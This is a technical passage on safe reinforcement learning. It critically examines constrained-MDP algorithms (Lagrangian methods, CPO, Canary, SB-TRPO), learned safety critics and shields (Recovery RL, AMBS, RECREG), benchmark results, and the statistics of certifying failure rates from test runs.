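None of the drone's policies has an expected cost of 25, yet their average approaches it. Adding up the price updates shows why. If the price never hits zero from above, then over $K$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) = \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\alpha K},$$

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as long as the price stays bounded. After 100 rounds the drone's average cost is 25.6. A theorem about this average describes an operator who saves all 100 policies and picks one at random before each flight. Operators normally deploy the last policy, and its expected cost is 40 or 10 depending on the round in which training stopped.

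Neural networks change more gradually than this drone, which reduces the oscillation, but the penalty weight can lag behind the policy. In the circle task, the Lagrangian method stayed roughly within budget until the robot learned to run, at around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. When Achiam and colleagues started with a penalty weight of 1,000 on a simpler robot, the cost stayed within the limit but the reward was substantially lower.

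One remedy is to adjust the penalty on cost with a PID controller, a tool from engineering. It responds to how far cost currently exceeds its limit, how much excess has accumulated, and how fast the excess is changing. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with and without this controller in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. The version with the controller exceeded the limit less during training on every task where either version exceeded it.

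*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that keeps a safety margin below the budget and shrinks it over time. The paper proves that after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations, the current policy's expected reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best and its constraint violation is exactly zero. This guarantee applies to the last policy, so it removes the gap between the average and the deployed policy, but reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of iterations by 20,000. "Zero violation" still refers to the expected cost, so with a budget of 25, a policy that costs 100 on one run in four and 0 on the rest has zero violation.

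### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm introduced by Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy within the cost limit throughout training. This is hard because the agent has data only from its current policy $\pi_k$ and cannot measure a new policy's cost without running it.

CPO therefore estimates the cost from the advantage $A_C(s,a)$. This is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ from the start. For a candidate policy $\pi$, the estimate is

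$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big].$$

The estimate uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, so it is reliable only if the two policies behave alike. CPO enforces this with a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy $\pi_k$ is at most $\delta$. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Each update picks the policy with the highest estimated reward from those in the trust region whose estimated cost is at most $d$. The weight on cost is recalculated at each update, so it cannot lag.

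If the program solves each update exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is about 1,400, so even $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives a slack of 140. With a budget of 25, the theorem therefore limits the cost to 165. If no step costs more than 1, this limit is uninformative, because the discounted cost of any policy is at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

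| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Largest possible discounted cost | Slack in the bound ($\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 140 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 14,100 |

So the bound is informative only for short horizons. At $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the slack to 2.5 with the same $\varepsilon$ would require a $\delta$ about 3,000 times smaller, though a somewhat smaller reduction might be enough because $\varepsilon$ also shrinks as the two policies get closer. Achiam and colleagues derive another update that provably respects the budget at every step, but they do not use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

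The bound's most serious omission is estimation error. The theorem treats $J_C(\pi_k)$ and the advantages as known, but the program estimates them from a batch of runs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO's bound to another kind of constraint and notes that both versions omit this error. The error can be large. If one run in four costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 4.3, so an estimate of 25 is compatible with a true mean of 33. If instead one run in a hundred costs 2,500, the mean is still 25, but 37% of batches of 100 runs contain no costly run. The program then estimates the cost as zero and treats the whole budget as available. The theorem by Mestres and colleagues does account for sampling error.

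CPO's implementation introduces other gaps. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, then checks the result against the same sample estimates. When no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that aims only to reduce cost, and the bound does not apply to the resulting policy. The bound also concerns discounted cost, in which a late crash counts for little, as in discounted LTL.

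CPO did much better in the original experiments than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained networks to control simulated robots with up to 102 state dimensions. CPO followed the limit almost exactly in the simplest environments and approximately in the rest, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. In most of these runs, they added a safety margin by raising the cost by a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. The margin made up for nearly all of the approximation error, but it depends on a learned model and has no formal proof.

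### Limits on the tail

A designer who cares about bad runs can put the limit on them. Compare two policies that both meet a budget of 25:

| | Every run costs 25 | One run in four costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of a cost above 50 | 0 | 25% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of runs | 25 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 43 |

The second row leads to a value-at-risk constraint, $\Pr(C > \ell) \le q$, where $C$ is the cost of a whole run, $\ell$ is a limit and $q$ is the share of runs allowed to exceed it. A learner can treat this as an ordinary constraint on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to each run over the limit and 0 to the others. But when $q$ is small, nearly all runs get 0, which gives the learner little information to learn from.

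The third row is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction $q$ of runs. Algorithms compute it with the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_q = \min_{\eta}\Big(\eta + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

A policy whose CVaR is at most $\ell$ also meets the value-at-risk constraint, and CVaR accounts for how far the bad runs exceed the limit. But with $q = 2\%$, the CVaR estimate uses only two runs from a batch of 100. Tangri and Calliess show that, for $N$ runs, the relative variance of the estimate scales as $1/(qN)$.

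Their own method, Canary, replaces the tail with the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, which every run helps to estimate. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$\Pr(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2} \qquad \text{for } \mu < \ell$$

The right-hand side is at most $q$ when $\ell - \mu \ge \sigma\sqrt{1/q - 1}$. For $q = 2\%$, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

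The costs of trained policies are not normally distributed. If they were, keeping the mean cost about two standard deviations below the limit would be enough. In a task where a four-legged robot has to save energy, the mean ended up 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution would put the chance of exceeding the limit at around one in a billion, but the measured rate was one in 500.

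Tangri and Calliess compared methods on this task and two others, with 30 training runs each and a tolerated share of 2%. Each percentage below is the share of episodes over the limit during the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

| Task | Canary | CVaR version of CPO | CPO charging 1 per run over the limit | PPO without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | 0.2%; 81 | 3.8%; 123 | 3.0%; 203 | 69%; 1,321 |
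| Avoiding hazards | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 51%; 69 |
| Icy grid | 1.6%; 0.67 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 31%; 1.0 |

Canary was the only method whose average stayed below 2% on all three tasks, but it also had the lowest reward of the four methods on each. The low rates in the table are measurements that its inequality did not certify. On the first two tasks, no training run ended up satisfying the Cantelli condition. At the median distances of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, the inequality limits the share of costly runs to only 2.6% and 3.8%.

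Canary also assumes that costs occur often enough to estimate. If a batch contains no examples of a rare disaster, the estimates of both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are too low, and the resulting margin is too small when it is most needed.

### Limits on every step

A per-step constraint limits the cost at each step, for example by requiring $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le w$ for every $t$. The drone then cannot concentrate all its permitted violations in one long pass beside a wall. If $c_t$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the constraint limits the chance of a violation at each step, and these small chances add up over a run. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any violation in 1,000 steps, the designer needs a $w$ of about one in 100,000. The learner must then estimate 1,000 small probabilities instead of one sum, and violations at any given step are too rare to appear in a normal batch.

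The strictest safety constraint allows no violation at any step of any run. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that a constrained MDP can express this with a cost budget of zero. Costs cannot be negative, so if the average is zero, practically every run has zero cost. In theory, the standard constrained MDP framework can therefore provide an absolute guarantee.

In practice, a zero budget causes problems for both algorithms. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier can never decrease, because no policy has an expected cost below zero, and the result depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. CPO gets stuck taking recovery steps. Suppose the drone's destination lies in a narrow street where it sometimes crashes early in training. The quickest way to reduce crashes is to stay out of the street, so the recovery steps teach the drone to avoid it, and the drone never learns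 to fly there safely. Wagner and colleagues prove that this can happen in a small MDP. Their alternative requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction (75% in the experiments) of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that, with exact updates in a finite MDP where a zero-cost policy exists, the expected cost tends to zero and the reward tends to the highest that a zero-cost policy can achieve.

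### What constrained algorithms achieve in tests

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten established algorithms, all with a budget of zero, on seven tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation for SB-TRPO and four of the ten. TRPO is a trust-region algorithm that ignores costs, and CUP is related to CPO.

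| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Point Push | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Car Push | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Point Goal | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Car Goal | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

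On the four hard tasks (Push and Goal), every algorithm broke the rule in at least 7% of episodes. CPO looks best in several rows, but its average reward was negative on five of the seven tasks, which fits the problem with recovery steps. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task but was less safe than CPO on three of the four hard ones. Relaxing the cost budget from 0 to 15 did not solve the older algorithms' problems. On the easier tasks, they became much less safe and gained little reward.

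CRAX reports more favourable results because its test is more lenient. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe learning methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps and ten seeds each. They call a policy safe when its average cost per episode is below 25.

| Method | Share of the 24 settings with a safe average | Settings where it was safe and earned the most |
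|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS (a trust-region method) | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled price | 79% | 1 |
| P3O (a penalty that grows during violations) | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté (adds the remaining budget to the state) | 25% | 1 |
| PPO without constraints | 12% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of settings here, but on the Goal tasks in Safety Gymnasium it completed fewer than half of its episodes without a violation. Both results are possible because an average cost below 25 still allows many violations. The final averages in CRAX also do not show costs earlier in training. On a task where a humanoid must respect a speed limit, three of the four methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues analysed exceeded the budget before reaching a safe final policy. P3O's average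 overshoot was larger than the entire budget. Rankings also depend on tuning. On a pushing task, reducing one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight constrained algorithms outside robotics in *SafeOR-Gym*, a set of planning problems from industry, such as scheduling power stations and blending fuels. Most of the problems are deterministic, so a conventional solver can find the true optimum for comparison. They counted a problem as reasonably solved if the reward came within 35% of the optimum and the average cost stayed below 25. At least one algorithm managed this in five of the eight problems discussed in detail, but none did in the blending problem or in two problems of scheduling chemical production. In such problems, a tiny change in an action can switch the plant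 to a different sequence of tasks, so the cost jumps and the multiplier a Lagrangian method puts on cost becomes noisy.

The clearest data on single episodes come from *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a study of whether image-recognition models can help a car avoid collisions. Its baseline was PPO-Lagrangian with a cost budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a violation if it cost more than 25 and as a catastrophe if it cost more than 100. The first three rows come from a driving simulator, with 50 test episodes per trained policy, and the last comes from a different simulator, with 200.

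| Setting | Trained policies | Mean cost | Violations | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy traffic | 3 | 81 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Medium traffic | 5 | 176 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Hard traffic | 10 | 150 | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| Car avoiding obstacles | 6 | 36 | 20.8% | 13.2% |

The baseline missed its budget in every row, so most of these catastrophes reflect a failure to meet the constraint. One policy in medium traffic met it, with a mean cost of 17, but still had a catastrophe in 3 of its 50 episodes. Episode costs cluster at the extremes. In hard traffic, about 60% of episodes had a cost of 25 or less, and four-fifths of the rest exceeded 100.

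The measurements used to set the penalty were also misleading. At the end of training, the average cost in the three traffic settings was between 30 and 41, far below the test results. The test scenarios came from the training pool, but training included random variation in the actions and the traffic, and testing did not. These policies trained for one million steps, compared with 500 million in CRAX, which may explain part of the difference in results.

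A low cost can also mean that the agent did very little. Tetteh and Fleming found that no agent completed even the first stage of a simulated racetrack route in any of 1,000 test episodes. The methods with lower costs were mostly those that had driven less far.

### When an average is the right limit

Expected-cost constraints suit quantities that add up over many runs and matter only as a total, such as energy, wear or delivery delays. The owner of a drone fleet, for example, has no reason to care which flights were expensive. If each flight has a one-in-four chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing, 10,000 independent flights will cost about 250,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,300, or less than 2% of the total.

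The right limit on a quantity can depend on whether individual runs matter. Wagner and colleagues give a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out as an example of a soft constraint, for which a limit on the average is appropriate. Tangri and Calliess instead put a tail limit on a robot's battery use. The tail limit is better if running out would strand the robot, because average use can stay within the battery's capacity while many missions still end early. A limit on average use is suitable when the concern is the electricity bill.

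For collisions, a limit on average cost is adequate only if the limit is close to zero and the agent can gather enough runs to estimate how often very rare events happen. Even then, the certificate covers only the policy's expected cost in conditions like those it was trained in. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining their own method with safeguards that act during deployment.

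## Learned risk estimates and the evidence that a policy is safer

A safeguard that acts during deployment must judge before each action whether that action could lead to a violation. Calculating this exactly requires the environment's transition probabilities and enough computing power to trace their consequences. Many methods instead learn to estimate the risk from data. They need no hand-built model and can work from camera images, but they rely on a neural network's estimate instead of the exact calculation a proof would need.

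### Networks that predict violations

A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance of a future violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with its current policy. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the quantity it should learn by

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

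Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state at step $t$ violates the requirement and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the run. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability of a violation. A smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives later violations less weight, as in discounted LTL.

Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies:

1. Before training, engineers collect recorded transitions that include violations, for instance ones staged under human supervision. The critic and a recovery policy learn from these records.
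2. At each step, a task policy trained only for reward proposes an action.
3. If the critic's estimate is at most a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the agent executes the proposal. Otherwise the recovery policy, trained to lower the critic's estimate, chooses the action.
4. The critic and both policies continue to learn from the result.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated settings and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Recovery RL traded off violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot.

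The proof fails at step 3. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the switch protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk. In a small MDP with known probabilities, a program could solve the equation for $Q_{\text{risk}}$ exactly. Recovery RL instead fits a network to sampled transitions by minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. That difference can be small on average but large in the one state where a drone is about to hit a wall, especially if few samples came from there. For Krasowski and colleagues, a provably safe check may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, and a fitted network can make both mistakes.

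*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that its critic classified a "non-negligible fraction" of unsafe actions as safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the critic predicted failures on uneven terrain about 25 steps ahead, compared with 17 for an existing failure predictor, SafeFall, but it raised false alarms in 6.1% of safe episodes, compared with 1.3% for SafeFall. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that such critics often learn a score that does not match the actual probability of a violation. A threshold of 0.01 may therefore correspond to a real risk well above or below 1%.

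Small error rates also add up. If a critic misses 5% of dangerous proposals and a task policy makes 20 such proposals per flight, the critic has a 64% chance of missing at least one, assuming its errors are independent. Training can make this worse, because the policy may learn to exploit the critic's errors, as it can with a learned definition of safety.

### Looking ahead in an emulator and in a learned simulator

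Another approach is to simulate an action's consequences before taking it. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, did this with the emulator that runs the games, so their predictions were exact. They first wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and checked seven trained agents against them, starting each game from 30 initial states. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. For example, every agent let the gun overheat in *Assault*, which an agent can always prevent by not firing.

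One shield for game-playing agents copies the current game state, tries sequences of actions up to a fixed length and blocks any action that cannot be continued safely for that long. With a look-ahead of five steps, it made the agents satisfy every property whose violations result from very recent actions, without retraining. Other properties required looking much further ahead. In *Bowling*, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. One of the agents violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield.

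The look-ahead is hard to extend because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. The guarantee also permits some crashes. If no safe sequence exists, for example because the shield detected the danger too late, the shield returns control to the original policy, and this counts as compliance under the formal definition of bounded safety.

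Most real systems have no perfect emulator. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a simulator from images and trains its policy inside it. Before each action, the paper's method, AMBS, simulates 512 futures from the current state. Each future lasts 15 steps, and a safety critic extends the look-ahead to 30 steps by estimating the danger beyond that point. The agent takes the proposed action if at least 99% of the futures appear safe. Otherwise, a learned backup policy chooses the action.

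AMBS comes with a theorem about the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps. Suppose that, in every state, the learned simulator's probabilities for the next state are within $\epsilon/n$ of the true ones in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated safety probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, provided that the number of imagined futures $m$ satisfies

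$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

In the experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0.09 and the look-ahead was 30 steps, so the simulator would have to be accurate to within 0.003 in every state. Even then, 512 futures give $\delta \approx 0.25$, so the theorem allows one check in four to be off by more than 0.09. With a perfect simulator, the same 512 futures would reduce $\delta$ to about 0.0005.

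Nobody knows whether the learned simulator was that accurate. DreamerV3's training reduces an upper bound on its error but does not show that the error is below 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that AMBS gives up the strict guarantees of classical shields. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the more dangerous consequence of simulator error, a filter that is overconfident in unsafe regions. It proposes estimating the error from observations during deployment and correcting the safety estimate accordingly, but the correction also relies on an estimate.

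AMBS still reduced violations, with a large drop in one game. During training on *Kung-Fu Master*, the unshielded DreamerV3 agent committed 427,476 violations and the shielded agent committed 10,936. The results come from a single training run per game.

### What RECREG proves

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, adds theorems to the idea of a recovery policy. Recovery RL estimates the risk of continuing with the current mixture of task and recovery policies, whereas RECREG estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and following the backup policy from then on. A drone may therefore fly quickly towards a wall as long as the backup policy can still stop it, so RECREG needs to intervene less. When RECREG rejects an action, it also assigns that action a value of zero in the task policy's training, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it.

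At step $t$, the shield accepts an action only if this risk is below a budget $\epsilon_t$. The main theorem bounds the chance of a violation over the whole run by $\epsilon$ if the budgets sum to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup policy alone has a risk below $\epsilon$ from every starting state.

This statement is slightly too strong. Let $\epsilon$ be 10%, with a budget of 1% for the first step and 9% for the second. Suppose the first step carries a 9% risk whatever the drone does, and the backup policy takes no risk afterwards. Both of the theorem's conditions hold. The shield uses the backup policy for the first step, then accepts a task action with an 8% risk at the second. The total risk is $9\% + 0.91 \times 8\% \approx 16\%$. The correct limit is the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the budgets, which can reach $2\epsilon$. A designer can easily fix this by requiring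 that limit to stay below $\epsilon$. If the backup policy has no risk at the start, the theorem holds as written.

RECREG checks the risk in one of three modes, depending on the information available. In exact mode, it calculates the risk from the true transition probabilities. In model-based mode, it estimates those probabilities by counting transitions, and in model-free mode, it learns the risk directly with a tabular critic. The two learned modes also assume that the danger of every dangerous action shows up within a fixed number of steps $H$. This assumption excludes the slow risks behind the impossibility results for learning safety properties. It is reasonable for a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance, but less so for gradual wear.

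In model-based mode, each state-action pair must be visited on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$ times, where $\epsilon'$ is an error smaller than the risk allowed per step. One test environment is a slippery grid with 400 cells, 5 actions, 400 steps per episode, $H = 4$ and a tolerated risk of 5%. Spreading the 5% evenly over the episode allows 0.0125% per step, which means about 400 billion visits to each of 2,000 pairs. At the program's speed of about 1,000 steps per second, that would take about 26,000 years. Even if every step could use the full 5%, training would take weeks, while the actual runs lasted at most several hours. The trained agent was still safe in 99.8% of episodes, but the theorem does not explain this result because training fell far short of the required number of visits.

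A small version of *Pac-Man* with 8,124 states shows how results can worsen without exact knowledge. The target was to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes, and the highest possible return was about 1.

| Method | Source of the risk estimate | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | True probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| RECREG, model-based | Counted transitions | 98.4% | 0.063 |
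| RECREG, model-free | Learned critic | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| Q-learning, unprotected | None | 39.6% | 0.989 |

The agent was much safer with the learned critic than with ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, but it still committed about ten times the tolerated number of violations. Counting transitions brought violations close to the tolerated number, but the agent lost nearly all of its reward.

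### What remains in RECREG's deep-learning version

For camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3. The guarantees would carry over if the learned simulator were accurate enough and the other conditions held. The settings for the Safety Gym benchmark, in which a simulated vehicle drives to goals past hazards, do not meet them:

| Condition | What the theorems need | Deep version |
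|---|---|---|
| Risk budgets | Sum of at most $\epsilon$ | 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, a sum of 10 |
| Simulator error | At most 0.00033 for every state and action | Unknown |
| Imagined futures per check | More than 100,000 | 512 |
| Memory of past events | Exact automaton state | A network's summary of the past |

A limit of 10 on a probability has no effect, because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the total risk below 5%, the designer would have to allow only 0.005% per step. With 512 futures, the smallest nonzero risk estimate is about 0.2%, so the estimates could not distinguish an acceptable action from one forty times too risky.

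Therefore, none of the theorems covers the deep version, and the evidence for it comes from measurements. The comparison included plain DreamerV3, AMBS and the augmented Lagrangian, a version of the Lagrangian method with an added penalty term. Each entry gives the average return followed by the violation rate, over five training runs.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Augmented Lagrangian | AMBS | Deep RECREG |
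|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2; 0.056 | 19.1; 0.011 | 16.7; 0.0038 | 17.3; 0.0050 |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6; 0.188 | 12.7; 0.034 | 6.4; 0.013 | 7.9; 0.021 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4; 0.084 | 11.2; 0.044 | 7.3; 0.0055 | 7.6; 0.0037 |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, deep RECREG reduced the violation rate by 91%, 89% and 96% on the three tasks, and the return by 22%, 62% and 57%. The augmented Lagrangian kept more of the return, but its violation rate was 1.6 to 12 times RECREG's. The results for RECREG and AMBS are too close to tell apart, since the standard errors are often nearly as large as the rates. RECREG's better theory therefore brought no measurable gain in safety over AMBS on these tasks. If the figures are rates per step, as their size suggests, a rate of 0.005 means about five unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

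The benefit also depends on how much the safety rule conflicts with the task. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers. One rule required it to avoid enemies, watch its oxygen and surface only with a diver on board, which is also good play. Plain DreamerV3 already rarely violated this rule, and RECREG reduced the violation rate by only 16%. A second rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This matters less for the score, and RECREG reduced violations by 86%.

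### Three meanings of "safer"

The results for deep RECREG all show only that the policy committed fewer violations in tests than an ordinary policy did. Such a result depends on the policy chosen for comparison. In the 2023 Atari tests, AMBS reduced DreamerV3's violations in the racing game *Enduro* from 167,933 to 132,147, but Rainbow, an older algorithm without any safety mechanism, committed 108,000. The comparison also requires many runs. An experimenter needs about 4,700 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in the crash rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

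Safe policy improvement provides a proof relative to a baseline. The designer starts with runs recorded under an existing policy $\pi_b$ and wants a new policy $\pi$ such that

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a small permitted loss of expected return, and the probability refers to the randomness of the recorded data. A common procedure splits the recorded runs in two. The algorithm uses one half to find a promising policy and the other to test it. Because the new policy has not yet run, the test reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. It then calculates a lower confidence limit for the new policy's return. If this limit is too low, the operator keeps the old policy.

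Seldonian algorithms generalise the test. The designer specifies which behaviour is unacceptable, for example a crash rate above 1%, and how often the algorithm may be wrong. The algorithm returns a policy that passes the test or reports that it has found no solution. The designer can therefore set a limit that doesn't depend on the old policy's performance, but the limit usually still applies to an average.

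Long runs make such tests difficult. If the old policy chose each recorded action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.9, a run of 50 steps gets a weight of $1.8^{50}$, or about 6 trillion. A few runs then dominate the estimate, and the confidence limit becomes too loose to be useful. The method works best for short tasks and for new policies that stay close to the old one.

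A proof relative to a baseline also doesn't rule out the baseline's own faults. If the old drone policy crashes on 2% of flights, a policy proved no worse may do the same. Small permitted losses can also add up. Twenty updates that each raise the crash rate by 0.1 percentage points would double it to 4%, even if every certificate is correct. When $J$ measures delivery reward alone, a faster policy that crashes more often can count as an improvement. An absolute limit on crashes does not solve the problem of missing data. If the old policy never flew in fog, its records contain no information about what the new one would do there.

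A proof of safety at convergence applies to the policy that training approaches in the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli prove such a result for all three modes of RECREG on small environments. In the two learned modes, the result requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. Training that meets this condition cannot itself be safe, except in a simulator. Like other guarantees about the limit, the theorem also does not establish when the policy becomes safe.

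### What failure-free runs show

Suppose a finished policy completes $n$ independent test runs without a violation. If its true chance of a violation per run is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a violation, the violation rate may still be 0.3%. A fleet that makes 100,000 flights at this rate would have about 300 violations.

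The same calculation applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Aviation regulators use a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, by testing alone, takes about three billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need about 34 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

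These limits assume that the runs are independent. Giacobbe and Kroening found that an agent usually satisfied a property from all 30 starting states or from none, so 30 clean runs may provide little more evidence than one. Choosing the best of several candidates also invalidates the limit. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies, each of which fails on 3% of runs, and tests each one 100 times. There is a 62% chance that at least one policy has no failures. Its clean record would seem to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 3%, but the designer picked that policy because it was lucky. The designer needs fresh runs of the chosen policy and has to start counting again after any retraining.

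### When conditions change

A policy's failure rate depends on the situations it meets, so the rate can change even if the policy stays the same. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses an operational profile $O(x)$, the probability of encountering situation $x$ in use. The failure probability is the sum of $O(x)$ over all the situations in which the system fails.

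Suppose a drone never crashes in calm air but crashes on 20% of gusty flights. At an inland site where 1% of flights are gusty, its crash rate is 0.2%, and it has a 14% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a crash. On a coast where 30% of flights are gusty, its crash rate is 6%.

An operator can adjust the limit if the change in the profile is known. If no situation becomes more than $c$ times as frequent, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most $c$, so the limit after $n$ clean runs becomes $3c/n$. For the move to the coast, $c$ is 30, so the limit after 1,000 clean inland flights rises from 0.3% to 9%. If the new profile includes situations absent from the tests, their full share of flights has to be added to the limit. For example, if 5% of flights involve snow and the tests had none, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 5.3%, because the policy might fail on all of those flights.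 Proofs that account for errors in the environment model can sometimes give a lower limit, but they need a bound on the size of those errors.

### When a measured improvement is enough

Whether a policy without a safety proof is good enough to deploy depends mainly on how much harm one failure can do and on what the policy would replace. If a warehouse robot knocks over a box on 2% of its trips, it makes sense to replace it with one that has made 1,000 trips in the same warehouse without knocking any over. The new robot's failure rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, and each failure does little harm. The same record would be far too weak for a passenger aircraft, because 1,000 flights without a failure can't show that a new system is nearly as safe as existing ones.

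The $3/n$ rule also helps to plan a policy's gradual introduction. After $n$ runs without a failure, another $n$ runs under the same conditions will produce at most three failures on average, at the same 95% confidence. An operator who could not accept three failures can begin with $n/10$ runs, which limits the expected number to 0.3, and expand as failure-free runs accumulate. This works only if someone detects failures reliably and can withdraw the policy quickly. The operator must also be able to accept at least one failure, so the method is unsuitable where failures would kill people.

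## Blocking every action that could lead to harm

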